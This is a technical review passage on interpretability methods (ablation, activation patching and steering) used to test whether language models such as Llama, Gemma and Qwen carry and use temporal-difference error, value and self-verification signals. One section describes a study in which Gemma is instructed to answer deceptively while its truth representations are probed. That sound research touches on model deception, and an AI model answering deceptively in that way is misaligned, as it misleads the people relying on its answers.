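An ablation that has no effect is hard to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy of the signal or recompute it in a later layer. Temporal-difference (TD) error is especially easy to recompute, because deleting the difference between two quantities can leave both quantities intact. In transformers constructed to run TD learning, zeroing the error stops learning because each layer has overwritten the reward. In a language model, the reward is still in the prompt, and later layers can read the activations at the reward's position.

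Other information can also stand in for the missing signal. Some networks that Xie trained without any rewards in their input still predicted the agents' choices well. The fine-tuned Llama model had an average surprise of 0.48 without rewards and 0.39 with them, compared with 1.39 for guessing. The agents tended to return to machines that had paid, so their past choices revealed a lot about the rewards. This may also explain why some networks that did receive rewards barely responded to edited ones. In the main test, editing the rewards raised the transformer's surprise by 0.08, but it raised the surprise of the agents' true rule by 2.07. Using the transformer as a stand-in for the agents would have wrongly suggested that reward hardly mattered to them.

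A null result is more convincing if the experimenter has checked that the signal stays absent from later layers and that the same method has an effect when applied to a signal the network is known to use. Deleting several suspected copies of the signal at once also helps, and researchers have run one such ablation on Gemma.

### Silencing TD latents in Llama

Demircan and colleagues ran the most direct ablation tests of a TD error signal in a language model. In their first task, Llama 3 70B played a game described in its prompt. In each episode it went left or right, found an apple or an orange depending on which way it went, then went left or right again and received points. The first move never earned points, so to do well Llama had to credit it for points that came later. The researchers ran the game 100 times, with 30 episodes each, and chose the moves in the first seven episodes at random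 to give Llama experience to learn from. The 70B model often found the best pair of moves, while the much smaller 8B version stayed near chance.

They then fitted Q-learning, a form of TD learning that estimates the value of each action, to Llama's moves. It predicted the moves better than a version that considered only immediate reward (negative log-likelihood of 2,729 against 2,864, where lower is better), so Llama seemed to take later points into account. The latent that best matched Q-learning's TD error was in layer 34, with a correlation of 0.58.

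Before each move, the researchers silenced the TD latent by setting it to zero and replacing Llama's layer 34 activations with the SAE's resulting reconstruction. Llama then did significantly worse at the game, and its moves looked less like Q-learning. As a control, they silenced the latent in the same layer that was least correlated with the TD error, which did not make the moves look less like Q-learning.

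In another test, they multiplied the TD latent by −10. Latents in later layers then correlated much less with Q-learning's values and errors. This fits the idea that Llama uses the error to compute values, but the intervention is extreme. A latent is normally never negative, and changing it from z to −10z shifts the activations by eleven times the latent's original contribution.

In the second task, Llama read the record of a Q-learning agent's moves on a 5 × 5 grid and predicted the next one. The agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for every other move. Llama predicted the moves better with the true rewards in the prompt than with random ones, so it was using reward to some extent. To get a stronger effect, the researchers silenced four latents, each in a different layer from layer 40 onwards and each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error. Llama's predictions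 became significantly worse, while silencing the least correlated latents in the same layers made very little difference.

In the 5 × 5 grid used for the silencing experiment, Llama could have succeeded partly by using a simpler strategy, which was to look up the best episode so far and assume that the agent would repeat the same moves. This strategy made predictions similar to Llama's in that grid, but it fell to about chance in a harder 7 × 7 grid with random starting points, where Llama still learned.

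The third task had no rewards. Llama read a list of 401 words generated by a random walk on a network of 15 nodes, with a word for each node, and predicted the next word. The nodes formed three groups of five. TD learning can be used here to estimate M(s, j), the expected number of future visits to node j starting from node s, with later visits counting for less. The error for node j is

δ_j = 1[s = j] + γM(s', j) − M(s, j),

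where 1[s = j] is 1 if the walk is at j and 0 otherwise. This is the usual formula with a visit to j in place of a reward. The best-matching latents had an average correlation of 0.60 with these errors and only 0.18 with a surprise signal based on counting transitions, which is some evidence that Llama tracks more than surprise.

Every node has four neighbours, so the next word can be predicted at most 25% of the time. Llama's accuracy was 24.3%. It fell to 18.9% when the researchers silenced the latent with the highest TD correlation, in layer 64. Random guessing among the 15 words would be right 6.7% of the time, so Llama lost about 30% of its advantage over guessing. The three groups of nodes also became harder to distinguish in layer 65's activations.

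Yet the correlation with TD error soon recovered in the layers after the lesion, although the correlation with M stayed lower. Either another latent already encoded the error or later layers recomputed it. Accuracy fell despite this recovery, so Llama may depend on the error at layer 64 in particular, before the correlation recovers. Alternatively, silencing the latent may have removed information other than the error, which did not come back.

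### Error, reward or general damage?

The control that Demircan and colleagues used, lesioning the latent least correlated with TD error, is too easy to pass. Each SAE in the first two tasks had 16,384 latents, but only a few dozen of them varied in any one layer. The least correlated latent might therefore be one that is hardly ever active, and zeroing a latent whose activation is already 0.01 will have almost no effect, whatever it represents. They do not report matching the control latents to the TD latents for activity, and they report no control lesion for the graph task. In the first task, they report the control only for the match with Q-learning. They compared the points Llama earned after the TD lesion with the points it earned running normally. If the normal runs used the original activations, some of the loss might come from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction.

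A stricter control compares the ablation with another that does equal general damage, to test whether they affect the ability of interest differently. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* uses this control for grammar. Zeroing the negative inputs to a small set of unusual neurons sharply reduced a model's scores on grammar tests. The control ablation covered many more neurons and harmed general text prediction by the same amount, but left grammar largely intact. On tests unrelated to grammar, the control did more harm than the original ablation, so general damage cannot explain both results.

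Even a control matched for activity would not show whether the TD latents carry error or just reward. In the earlier example of a game's last step, reward alone had a correlation of 0.92 with TD error, so a latent with a correlation of 0.58 could still carry only reward. Silencing a reward latent could also produce every effect in the first task. Without a record of its rewards, Llama would choose badly, behave less like Q-learning, and form worse values and errors in its later layers.

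There is some evidence that the latent is not a pure reward signal. In the plots Demircan and colleagues show, the layer 34 latent jumps when Llama gets an unexpected reward, and also when the game's rules change and Llama lands in an unexpected state. The graph task had no rewards, but its latent was a different one, from a separately trained SAE. That task also has an equivalent problem, because a visit to node j is the "reward" in the error for j. A latent that marked the walk's arrival at certain nodes could therefore correlate with the errors, and Llama plainly needs information about the walk's position.

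The TD error that these latents match is also smoothed. In the first task, the researchers averaged Q-learning's error over the last four moves, partly because this matched Llama's activations well. In the other two tasks, they averaged it over the whole history. These averages tend to shrink as the learner's estimates settle, so a latent that tracked progress through the task might match them fairly well. The grid results are evidence against progress being the whole explanation, because errors from an agent trained on random rewards matched Llama's latents less well.

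Two further experiments could separate these possibilities. The first applies the outcome-and-expectation test to the latent before silencing it. With the reward held fixed, a latent that carries TD error should be less active when Llama predicted that reward. The second sets the latent to its zero-error level once Llama has learned the game and outcomes match its predictions. The TD error is already close to zero by then, so the change should barely affect Llama's next move. If Llama's choices immediately get worse, the latent was probably carrying reward, value or something else that Llama needs to choose its actions.

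Demircan and colleagues repeated most of their analyses on Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B and found similar correlations, although neither model played the first game as well as Llama. They have good evidence that Llama depends on these latents, but weaker evidence that it depends on them for the error signal. The weaker evidence comes more from the pattern of correlations than from the lesions.

### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

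Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) report far larger effects in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They trained a small nonlinear probe to predict from a language model's residual stream whether the model would end up with the right answer. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, this prediction is the value of the model's current state. They ranked the individual numbers in the residual stream, which they call neurons, by the total size of the probe's weights on each, and called the top-ranked ones "value neurons".

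They zeroed the top 1% of value neurons in one layer at a time of Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a Qwen model further trained in reasoning by reinforcement learning. The table shows the ablated model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The intact model scored 75.2%. Wanda is a method for finding the parts of a network that matter most to its output, using the sizes of weights and activations.

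| Layer | Value neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed | Neurons chosen by Wanda zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 65.8% |

In another control, Xu and colleagues trained the same kind of probe to predict the next token, and zeroing its top 1% of neurons did no harm. So the value neurons matter to the model's performance. But a score of 1.2% is suspiciously low, because a model that had lost only its estimate of how well it was doing should still solve some of the easier problems.

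To check that the damage was specific, they tested other abilities after zeroing the value neurons in layer 2. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and from 82.2% to 66.2% on ARC (science questions). It changed little on two tests of factual recall, from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other. However, zeroing the value neurons had reduced MATH500 accuracy least in layer 2, so doing the same in layer 5 might still impair factual recall.

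The length of the answers could also produce this pattern. Suppose the ablation gives every token a 0.2% chance of containing an error that makes the whole answer wrong. A five-token answer to a factual question would then be correct 99% of the time, but a 300-token solution would be correct only 55% of the time. The ablation would have made the model slightly less reliable at everything, but the model would appear to have lost its ability to reason. A fairer comparison would use long answers that need little reasoning, such as reciting a text.

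Another problem, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the value neurons may overlap with coordinates that have very large activations. If a residual stream has 99 entries of size 1 and one of size 50, its length is about 51, and zeroing the large entry reduces it to about 10. Transformers typically divide this vector by a measure of its overall size before passing it to each module, so every remaining entry would arrive about five times larger than usual. Random neurons would rarely include the large entry, so ablating them is a poor control for this kind of damage.

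They partly addressed the problem with further controls in layer 2, zeroing coordinates that earlier research had identified as having extreme activations or unusual influence. The most harmful of these controls cut MATH500 accuracy to 65.8%, still far above 37.0%. They ran no such controls in the other three layers, where ablation did more harm. They also say that different training samples might lead the probe to select different neurons, and they describe the interventions as "preliminary insights rather than conclusive causal evidence". They are less cautious in their conclusion, where they say that the experiments confirm a specific tie to reward. They thank Nell Watson for an independent pre-registered replication that improved their understanding of the results.

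Even if these doubts were resolved, the ablation would show only that the model depends on its value neurons. A model could use value to select a continuation without computing an error. Xu and colleagues attribute the error to a separate set of "dopamine neurons", for which they have a different kind of evidence.

To find them, the researchers split each solution into paragraphs and restarted the model several times from the end of each one to estimate its chance of success. The TD error is the change in this estimate across a paragraph. They trained a probe to predict these errors from the activations and again ranked the neurons by the probe's weights. They trained and tested the probe only on changes larger than 0.3. Even then, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated errors averaged 0.28 across the layers of the 7B model, and it was 0.15 with a cut-off of 0.1. Individual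 neurons can appear to track the errors more closely. In the examples they show, neuron 1517 in layer 5 peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake.

They then tested the link between the two sets of neurons by zeroing the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers of a 14B version of the model and recording neuron 1517. Its peaks and dips moved, and it no longer followed the error. Zeroing a random 20% left its activity much the same. This suggests that the neuron depends on earlier value information, as an error signal should. But 20% is a very large ablation, given that zeroing 1% in a single layer could severely impair the smaller model. The experiment also doesn't test whether the model uses neuron 1517, because it measures how earlier neurons affect 1517 rather than how 1517 affects later computation.

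For the last piece of evidence, the researchers had the model write four possible continuations at the end of each paragraph, scored each one with the dopamine probe and kept the best. Average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when they picked a continuation at random and 67.3% when they asked the model how likely each one was to be correct. So the activations contain useful information about progress, but the experimenters' program, rather than the model, read the signal and acted on it. The researchers did not silence the dopamine neurons in any of these experiments to find out what the model does without them.

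### Choosing what to remove

Xu and colleagues selected neurons by the size of a probe's weights. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe's weights identify the features that a model uses. They studied a truth signal, which is similar to a mistake signal but concerns statements in the prompt rather than the model's own answers. They instructed Google's Gemma 2 9B to respond deceptively and had it answer "True" or "False" to factual statements. A linear probe at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

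The researchers split the activations into 16,384 SAE latents and ranked the latents twice, first by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe, and then by how strongly a tiny change in it would affect Gemma's preference for "True" over "False". Twelve latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, compared with the 0.6 expected by chance. But most of the latents that aligned best with the probe were not the ones Gemma's answer was most sensitive to.

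They then removed sets of 16 latents and counted how often Gemma's answer changed. The "shared" set contains latents near the top of both rankings. The "weighted by activity" set comes from a procedure that uses both each latent's activity and its alignment with the probe.

| Latents removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
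| Shared | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most sensitive for Gemma's answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the latents most aligned with the probe moved the probe's output three times as much as removing the shared set, but changed half as many answers. The aligned latents accounted for 13.9% of the activation vector's length and the shared set for 5.7%, so the size of the ablation does not explain why removing the aligned latents changed fewer answers. Alignment alone is a poor guide to a latent's effect on the probe's output, because that effect also depends on how active the latent is. A latent with an alignment of 0.9 and a typical activity of 0.01 adds 0.009 to the output, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and an activity of 5 adds 1.

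Tiwari and colleagues also projected out the probe's whole direction, which changed 18.1% of the answers, so the direction does affect Gemma's behaviour. The 82% of answers that stayed the same are harder to interpret, for the same reasons that any null result is weak evidence. The study covers one layer of one model, so the exact proportions may not carry over to error signals. Still, it gives reason for caution about ranking neurons by a probe's weights, and it makes the huge effect of the value neurons more puzzling. Those neurons may have been a lucky choice, or they may affect the model's behaviour for reasons that have little to do with value.

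After the ablation, Gemma still always answered "True" or "False", and its answers shifted in a consistent direction. In a test on 800 statements, removing shared latents turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. General damage would be less likely to produce such a lopsided result. Ablating TD error should also have a directional effect. If a latent carries only positive errors, ablating it should stop an agent from raising its estimates after good outcomes, but the agent should still lower them after bad ones. The Llama experiments mainly measured drops in points or accuracy, which cannot show that pattern.

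## Activation patching as a test of sufficiency

An ablation removes a signal from an otherwise normal run. Activation patching can instead restore one activation in a run that the experimenter has damaged to make some behaviour disappear. The experimenter then measures how much of the behaviour returns. If the model can again tell its wrong answers from its right ones, the restored activation was sufficient for that ability, given whatever the damage had left intact.

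### Restoring one activation

A typical experiment has three runs:

1. In the clean run, the network processes a normal input while the experimenter records its activations and its output.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter damages the part of the input that matters, so that the behaviour disappears.
3. In the patched run, the experimenter repeats the corrupted run but overwrites the activations at one position and one layer with those from the clean run. Later layers then compute as usual.

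The result is a fraction:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Suppose a model's preference for "wrong" over "right" is 6 in the clean run, 1 in the corrupted run and 4 in the patched run. The patch recovers 3/5, or 60%, of the preference lost to corruption. Repeating the patched run at many positions and layers maps where the information is as it moves through the network.

Patching can detect signals that ablation misses. Heimersheim and Nanda, in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), explain this with two small circuits. In one, either of two components can produce the output alone, and in the other, the output needs both. The table adds a third circuit that neither test would detect.

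| What the output needs | Restore one component in the corrupted run | Remove one component from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two | Behaviour returns | No change |
| Both of two | No change | Behaviour disappears |
| Any two of three | No change | No change |

The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) recommends restoration for finding activations that are sufficient but, because of redundancy, not necessary.

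The method's main weakness is that a patch copies everything at the chosen position. In Gemma 3 27B, for example, patching the residual stream at one token replaces all 5,376 numbers. If one of an agent's activation vectors holds both the latest reward and the old value estimate, restoring that vector could restore learning even though no part of it holds a TD error. A successful patch therefore shows that the network uses some information at that position, but further evidence is needed to identify that information.

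### Gemma's verdicts on its own answers

Kumaran and colleagues applied probing, patching and ablation to the same signal in experiments on Gemma's trivia answers. Gemma first gave a short answer and rated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A new prompt then contained the question, Gemma's answer, a line break and an instruction to verify the answer with Y or N. Finally, Gemma received its verdict and answered the question again, and its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

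Gemma is a lenient judge. It accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. The percentage of correct verdicts would be a poor measure of its skill, because a model that always replied Y would score 75.5%. Kumaran and colleagues instead used d' (pronounced "d-prime"), a measure of sensitivity from psychology:

d' = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted).

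The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A judge who accepts 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones has a d' of zero. The rounded figures for Gemma give 2.05 − 0.47 = 1.58, and the exact ones give 1.67. Gemma did better when another model had made up the wrong answers, with a d' of 2.57 for plausible ones and 5.08 for ones unrelated to the question.

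At the newline just after the answer, Gemma has processed the question and the answer but not the request to verify, because a transformer processes each token using only that token and earlier ones. A linear probe on the activations there, at layer 30 of 62, still predicted the coming verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. A baseline that combined Gemma's stated confidence, the probabilities of the answer tokens and the actual correctness of the answer reached 0.908. Among wrong answers alone, the probe reached 0.958 and the baseline 0.715.

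For the patching experiment, the researchers used 1,000 questions on which Gemma's clean d' was 1.17. They corrupted each run by replacing the starting vectors of the answer tokens with averages from other trials, leaving the question intact. This reduced d' to 0.09, so Gemma could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the newline state at layer 30 raised d' to 0.89:

recovery = (0.89 − 0.09) / (1.17 − 0.09) = 0.80 / 1.08 = 0.74.

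Restoring one state at one layer recovered 74% of Gemma's ability to detect its errors. The table compares the newline with the other restored positions.

| Position restored | Best layer | d' | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 1.23 | 106% |
| Newline after the answer | 30 | 0.89 | 74% |
| Next token after the newline | None | No rescue | 0% |
| Ninth token after the newline | None | No rescue | 0% |
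| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 | 107% |

The newline result is more informative than the two complete recoveries because the newline is neither part of the answer nor the place where Gemma produces its verdict. Restoring the last answer token at an early layer restores the answer itself, and Gemma produces its verdict directly from the last token of the prompt.

Probes could also predict the verdict from the two tokens after the newline, but restoring either token's activation rescued nothing at any layer, and ablating either one had almost no effect. Probing alone could not have distinguished these positions from the newline.

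They may still play a part in combination, as in the "any two of three" circuit. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of Gemma's stated confidence by some of the same researchers, hints at this. The researchers prevented the position that produces the confidence rating from attending to the newline. This had no effect with a long prompt, but with a much shorter one it changed up to 21% of the ratings. They suggest that in the long prompt the information may also travel through the many tokens in between.

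### Sufficient but not necessary

Kumaran and colleagues used mean ablation in the ablation half of the error-detection study. Removing the newline state alone changed d' by at most 0.06 at any layer, from a baseline of 1.20. Removing the last answer token sharply reduced d' in the early and middle layers, to −0.21 at layer 22, but had no lasting effect by layer 30.

Removing the newline state barely changed d' unless the last answer token's state was also removed. At layer 27, d' fell from 0.82 without the last answer token to 0.31 without either state. The drop at layer 28 was similar, from 1.05 to 0.58.

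In these layers, both positions probably hold enough information for Gemma to judge the answer, so either can make up for the loss of the other. That makes the newline state sufficient for most of Gemma's error detection but not necessary for it. Philosophers call an effect with several independently sufficient causes overdetermined, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes such redundancy as ubiquitous in brains and artificial networks. Because of this redundancy, ablation studies probably overlook far more components than researchers expect, according to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024).

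A single ablation would have been misleading for Gemma. Someone who removed only the newline state would have wrongly concluded that the model did not use a signal that a probe could decode almost perfectly. Removing only the answer token would have deleted the answer along with any evaluation of it.

The answer token and the newline are probably not the only states that carry the information. By layer 30, removing the answer token alone did no harm, and neither did removing both states. Yet restoring the newline at that layer recovered 74%. Some other part of the prompt must already have held enough information by then.

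The results were similar in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. Restoring the newline at layer 15 raised d' from 0.83 to 1.25, against a clean value of 1.44, a recovery of 69%. Removing the newline alone had little effect, but at the same layer, removing both the newline and the answer token left a d' of 0.45, compared with 0.93 when only the answer token was removed. However, the corruption reduced sensitivity much less in Qwen. More than half of Qwen's sensitivity remained when the model no longer had access to its answer, probably because the question alone indicated how hard it was, and a model can achieve a respectable d' by rejecting answers to hard questions.

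### Error, confidence or a copy of the answer?

Restoring the newline state would rescue error detection even if that state held only a copy of the answer, which later layers then compared with the question. Kumaran and colleagues' study of stated confidence tests this possibility by moving the newline state from one trial into a trial with a different question. States from low-confidence trials lowered Gemma's confidence in high-confidence trials, and states from high-confidence trials raised it in low-confidence trials. These shifts were larger than the disruption caused by swapping states between trials with equal confidence.

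Swapping the newline state between two confident trials did not make Gemma doubtful. It should have if the state mainly carried the answer, because the swap would have paired each question with the answer to another question. The state therefore seems to carry an evaluation that makes sense apart from the particular answer. However, the swaps tested stated confidence, not Y or N verdicts.

It is harder to say whether Gemma uses this evaluation as an error signal or as a measure of confidence. For a finished answer the two are nearly the same, because having low confidence that an answer is right means thinking it is probably wrong. The signal is graded. The probe's output correlated at 0.91 with the strength of Gemma's verdict, 0.60 with its stated confidence and only 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

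Kumaran and colleagues argue that this is a special kind of confidence. Gemma always chose the most probable token, so the probabilities behind an answer tend to favour that answer even when it is wrong. Rejecting the answer therefore requires a partly separate evaluation that can conflict with the original choice. Consistent with this, the answer's token probabilities barely predicted which wrong answers Gemma would reject. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, a probe on the newline state predicted which revisions would succeed with an AUROC of 0.61, while a combination of Gemma's outputs did no better than chance.

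The patching and ablation experiments measured only how Gemma judged the answer, so they do not show whether the signal also drives correction. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had accepted, but the prompt for its second attempt included the verdict. The "N" in the prompt, rather than the state at the newline, may have caused the revisions. An experimenter could test this by swapping in the newline state from a rejected answer, leaving the verdict out of the prompt and counting how often Gemma changes its answer.

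The result may also depend on asking about a finished answer. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026), four models reported their confidence while working through a problem step by step, and their confidence still averaged between 95.1% and 99.9% at their first reasoning error. Yuan and colleagues, whose tests on mathematical reasoning included patching, concluded that the error signal there was diagnostic and not causal.

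### Decodable and causal are different properties

In a study of image recognition, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found the same kind of mismatch in both directions. They trained a vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid, and the trained network counted without error. A vision transformer cuts an image into squares and gives each square its own token. It produces its answer from a separate summary token.

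The researchers compared an image of two objects, A and B, with a copy that had B removed. They then copied the activations for A from the two-object run into the one-object run. A looks the same in both images, so the patch adds no visible object. Patching in the middle layers still changed the network's object count from 1 to 2, and the reverse patch changed it from 2 to 1. The activations for A must therefore have carried some information about the rest of the image.

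Linear probes did poorly at reading the total count from object tokens in those layers. Their accuracy exceeded 90% only in the final layers, where patching the same tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes could read the count from the summary token with more than 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

Huang and Chang tentatively attribute this to timing. In the middle layers, attention may still be collecting information from the object tokens and writing it into the summary token, so a patch to the summary token soon becomes outdated. By the final layers this transfer is over, so what the object tokens contain no longer matters.

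| | Patching changes the output | Patching changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Probes read the signal well | Newline after Gemma's answer, layer 30 | Tokens after that newline; summary token in the middle layers |
| Probes read the signal poorly | Object tokens in the middle layers | Summary token in the early layers |

In the bottom left cell, "poorly decodable" applies only to the exact total, which is what the probes tested for. The object tokens may hold something cruder that a different probe could find. In another test, the researchers copied the token for one shape from a three-object image into an image that contained only that shape. The answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3. The probe and the network may therefore have been reading different quantities. Probing an agent for δ could miss a causal signal in the same way if the agent tracked only whether things were going better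 or worse than expected.

The study covers one small network and 20 pairs of images, and it does not concern errors. Language models provide a case that does, in which decodable information also fails to reach the output. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-3B prompts that assigned a word to each of two keys, with long stretches of filler, and then asked for the first word. When the model gave the wrong word, a linear probe on its final layer could still recover the right one 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. Having the correct answer in a decodable form was therefore not enough for the model to avoid the mistake.

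### Patching a single direction

Since a whole-state patch carries so much, researchers often try to copy only the part that interests them. Given a direction v of length 1, they measure how far the clean and corrupted activations extend along it, p_clean and p_corrupted, and compute

h_patched = h_corrupted + (p_clean − p_corrupted)v.

The patch changes the activation only along the direction v. A popular method for finding v, distributed alignment search, trains it until the patch has the desired effect on the output.

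Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can work by opening a pathway that the network does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃.

The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could change the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only the third carries the input to the output. When the input is 1, h = (1, 0, 1). Patching in the state for an input of 5, which is (5, 0, 5), along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to have found where the network stores x, although neither of the units it changed contributes to the output in normal operation.

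The example applies to error signals. Suppose h₁ is a mistake signal that the model doesn't use, and h₂ is a normally inactive direction that would make the model withdraw its answer if activated. A patch along their sum would make the model withdraw answers whenever the mistake signal was high. The patch would have created this connection, but the experimenter would report it as a finding about the model.

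Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that mention Mary and John and then describe John giving something to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". Patching along a trained direction in the layer 8 MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the entire MLP increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the next weights ignore, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. The same change lowered the effect of a direction in the residual stream only from 140.7% to 127.5%, and they accept that direction as faithful to the model's normal computation.

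Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that in the three-unit network even h₃, the obviously correct direction, fails the check. It splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching with only the second part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. If that part is rescaled to length 1, the output reaches 5, but the same is true for the suspect direction, so the rescaled check cannot distinguish the two directions in this network.

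Wu and colleagues also object that the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. Patching along the trained MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, while they routinely achieve far higher rates, such as about 85% in one study. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters, because several components often contribute to the same decision. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases of dormant pathways as interesting facts about a network's latent causal structure. That may be fair if the question is what a network could do, but a dormant pathway is not evidence that the network normally uses an error signal.

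In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that several common interventions often produce activations unlike any the network produces by itself. For instance, if natural states fill a circle of radius 1, patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They consider this mismatch harmless when later layers ignore it, but not when it activates hidden pathways.

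Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. The whole-state patch involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of separate parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. In one task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a trained direction in the last state before the output had three times the effect of patching the whole state. Across 14 models, most of this excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the whole-state effect instead of maximising its own.

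They also found places where patching a trained direction changed the output but patching the whole state had no significant effect, and advise against treating such results as evidence of use. The comparison does not detect every problem. In the three-unit network, for example, patching either the suspect direction or the whole state moves the output from 1 to 5.

These objections do little to weaken the error-detection result in Gemma, because Kumaran and colleagues restored whole states and trained no direction. An intact newline after a corrupted answer is still an unusual combination, but in the study of stated confidence, they checked the size of the changes their interventions made and found them within the normal variation between trials. Whole-state patching cannot isolate the evaluation from everything else at the newline. An experimenter could try restoring only the direction that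 the verdict probe reads. Because the probe is fitted to activations and not trained to change the output, this direction is less likely to exploit a dormant pathway. A recovery close to 74% would be good evidence that Gemma relies on the same signal as the probe.

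## Steering as a test of control

Ablation takes a signal away, and activation patching copies one in from another run. Steering lets the experimenter choose how strong the signal should be, by adding a direction to the activations while the network runs:

h' = h + αv.

Here v is a direction of length 1, and α sets how far we push the state along it. With h = (2, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 0.5, the new state is (2.3, 1.4), and the output of a probe that projects onto v rises from 2 to 2.5. A negative α pushes the state the other way, so steering can create false errors of either sign.

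### What a steering effect should look like

A steering effect should grow with the size of the change to the signal and reverse when the direction of the change is reversed. Testing both directions helps rule out damage to the model, which usually has a similar effect either way. For example, if raising a surprise signal makes a model less sure of its next word and lowering the signal does too, the experimenter has probably just disturbed the model.

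A graded effect can look sudden, though. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat steering as adding a fixed amount to the log odds of a behaviour:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + kα)),

where b is the log odds without steering and k is the effect of one unit of push. Say a model withdraws 1.8% of its answers, so that b = −4, and let k = 1. A push of 1 raises the figure only to 4.7%, a push of 4 raises it to 50%, and a push of 8 to 98%. An experimenter who stopped at 1 might report that nothing had happened. When Bigelow and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards various personas, a model of this kind predicted its answers at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.98. So it is better to measure log odds than to count how often a behaviour occurs,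 especially if the behaviour is rare.

The push should also be of a size that occurs naturally. If h·v averages 2 after right answers and 3 after wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5, then a push of 1 moves h·v from its average for right answers to its average for wrong ones. A push of 20 produces activations that never occur in normal operation. Papers often give the size of a push as a percentage of the activation vector's length, which can be misleading because most of that length lies along other directions. In this example, a push of 5% on an activation of length 100 is ten standard deviations.

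The usual control is to steer with a random vector of the same length. This is worth running but easy to pass, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Adding a random vector of length 5 therefore moves the activations by only about 0.08 along any particular direction that later layers use. A harder control is to steer along a second direction that a probe can decode but that encodes something other than error, such as the difficulty of the question.

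The choice of v also matters. Experimenters often use a probe's weights, but these can differ from the direction in which the error moves the activations. Suppose h₁ is the error plus the length of the question, and h₂ is the length alone. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers the error perfectly, but raising the error by 1 moves the activations by (1, 0), leaving h₂ unchanged. If the next layer reads only h₂, the network doesn't use the error, yet steering along the probe's weights will change its output because it changes h₂. The average activations with an error minus the average without one gives the right direction here, but the two sets of examples must be well matched, because any other difference between them also affects the result.

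Even an effect that passes all these tests may show only that later layers can respond to the direction. For small α, adding αv to the activations changes the output by roughly α(g·v), where g describes how sensitive the output is to each activation. The experimenter chooses α, and g·v depends on the later layers and on v, so the effect doesn't depend on how much the activations vary along v in normal operation. A model might hedge whenever an experimenter pushes its activations along v, even if its own mistakes never move them that way. To show that the model uses the direction, the experimenter also has to show that mistakes move the activations along v, and that holding the activations at their average along v weakens the model's normal response to mistakes.

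### Surprise and the spread of predictions

Asvin G. and Lindsey have the clearest steering result for an error signal in a language model. They wanted to know why chat models are more confident when they continue their own text than when they continue another model's. Their measure of confidence was the entropy of the prediction for the next token,

H = −Σ p log p,

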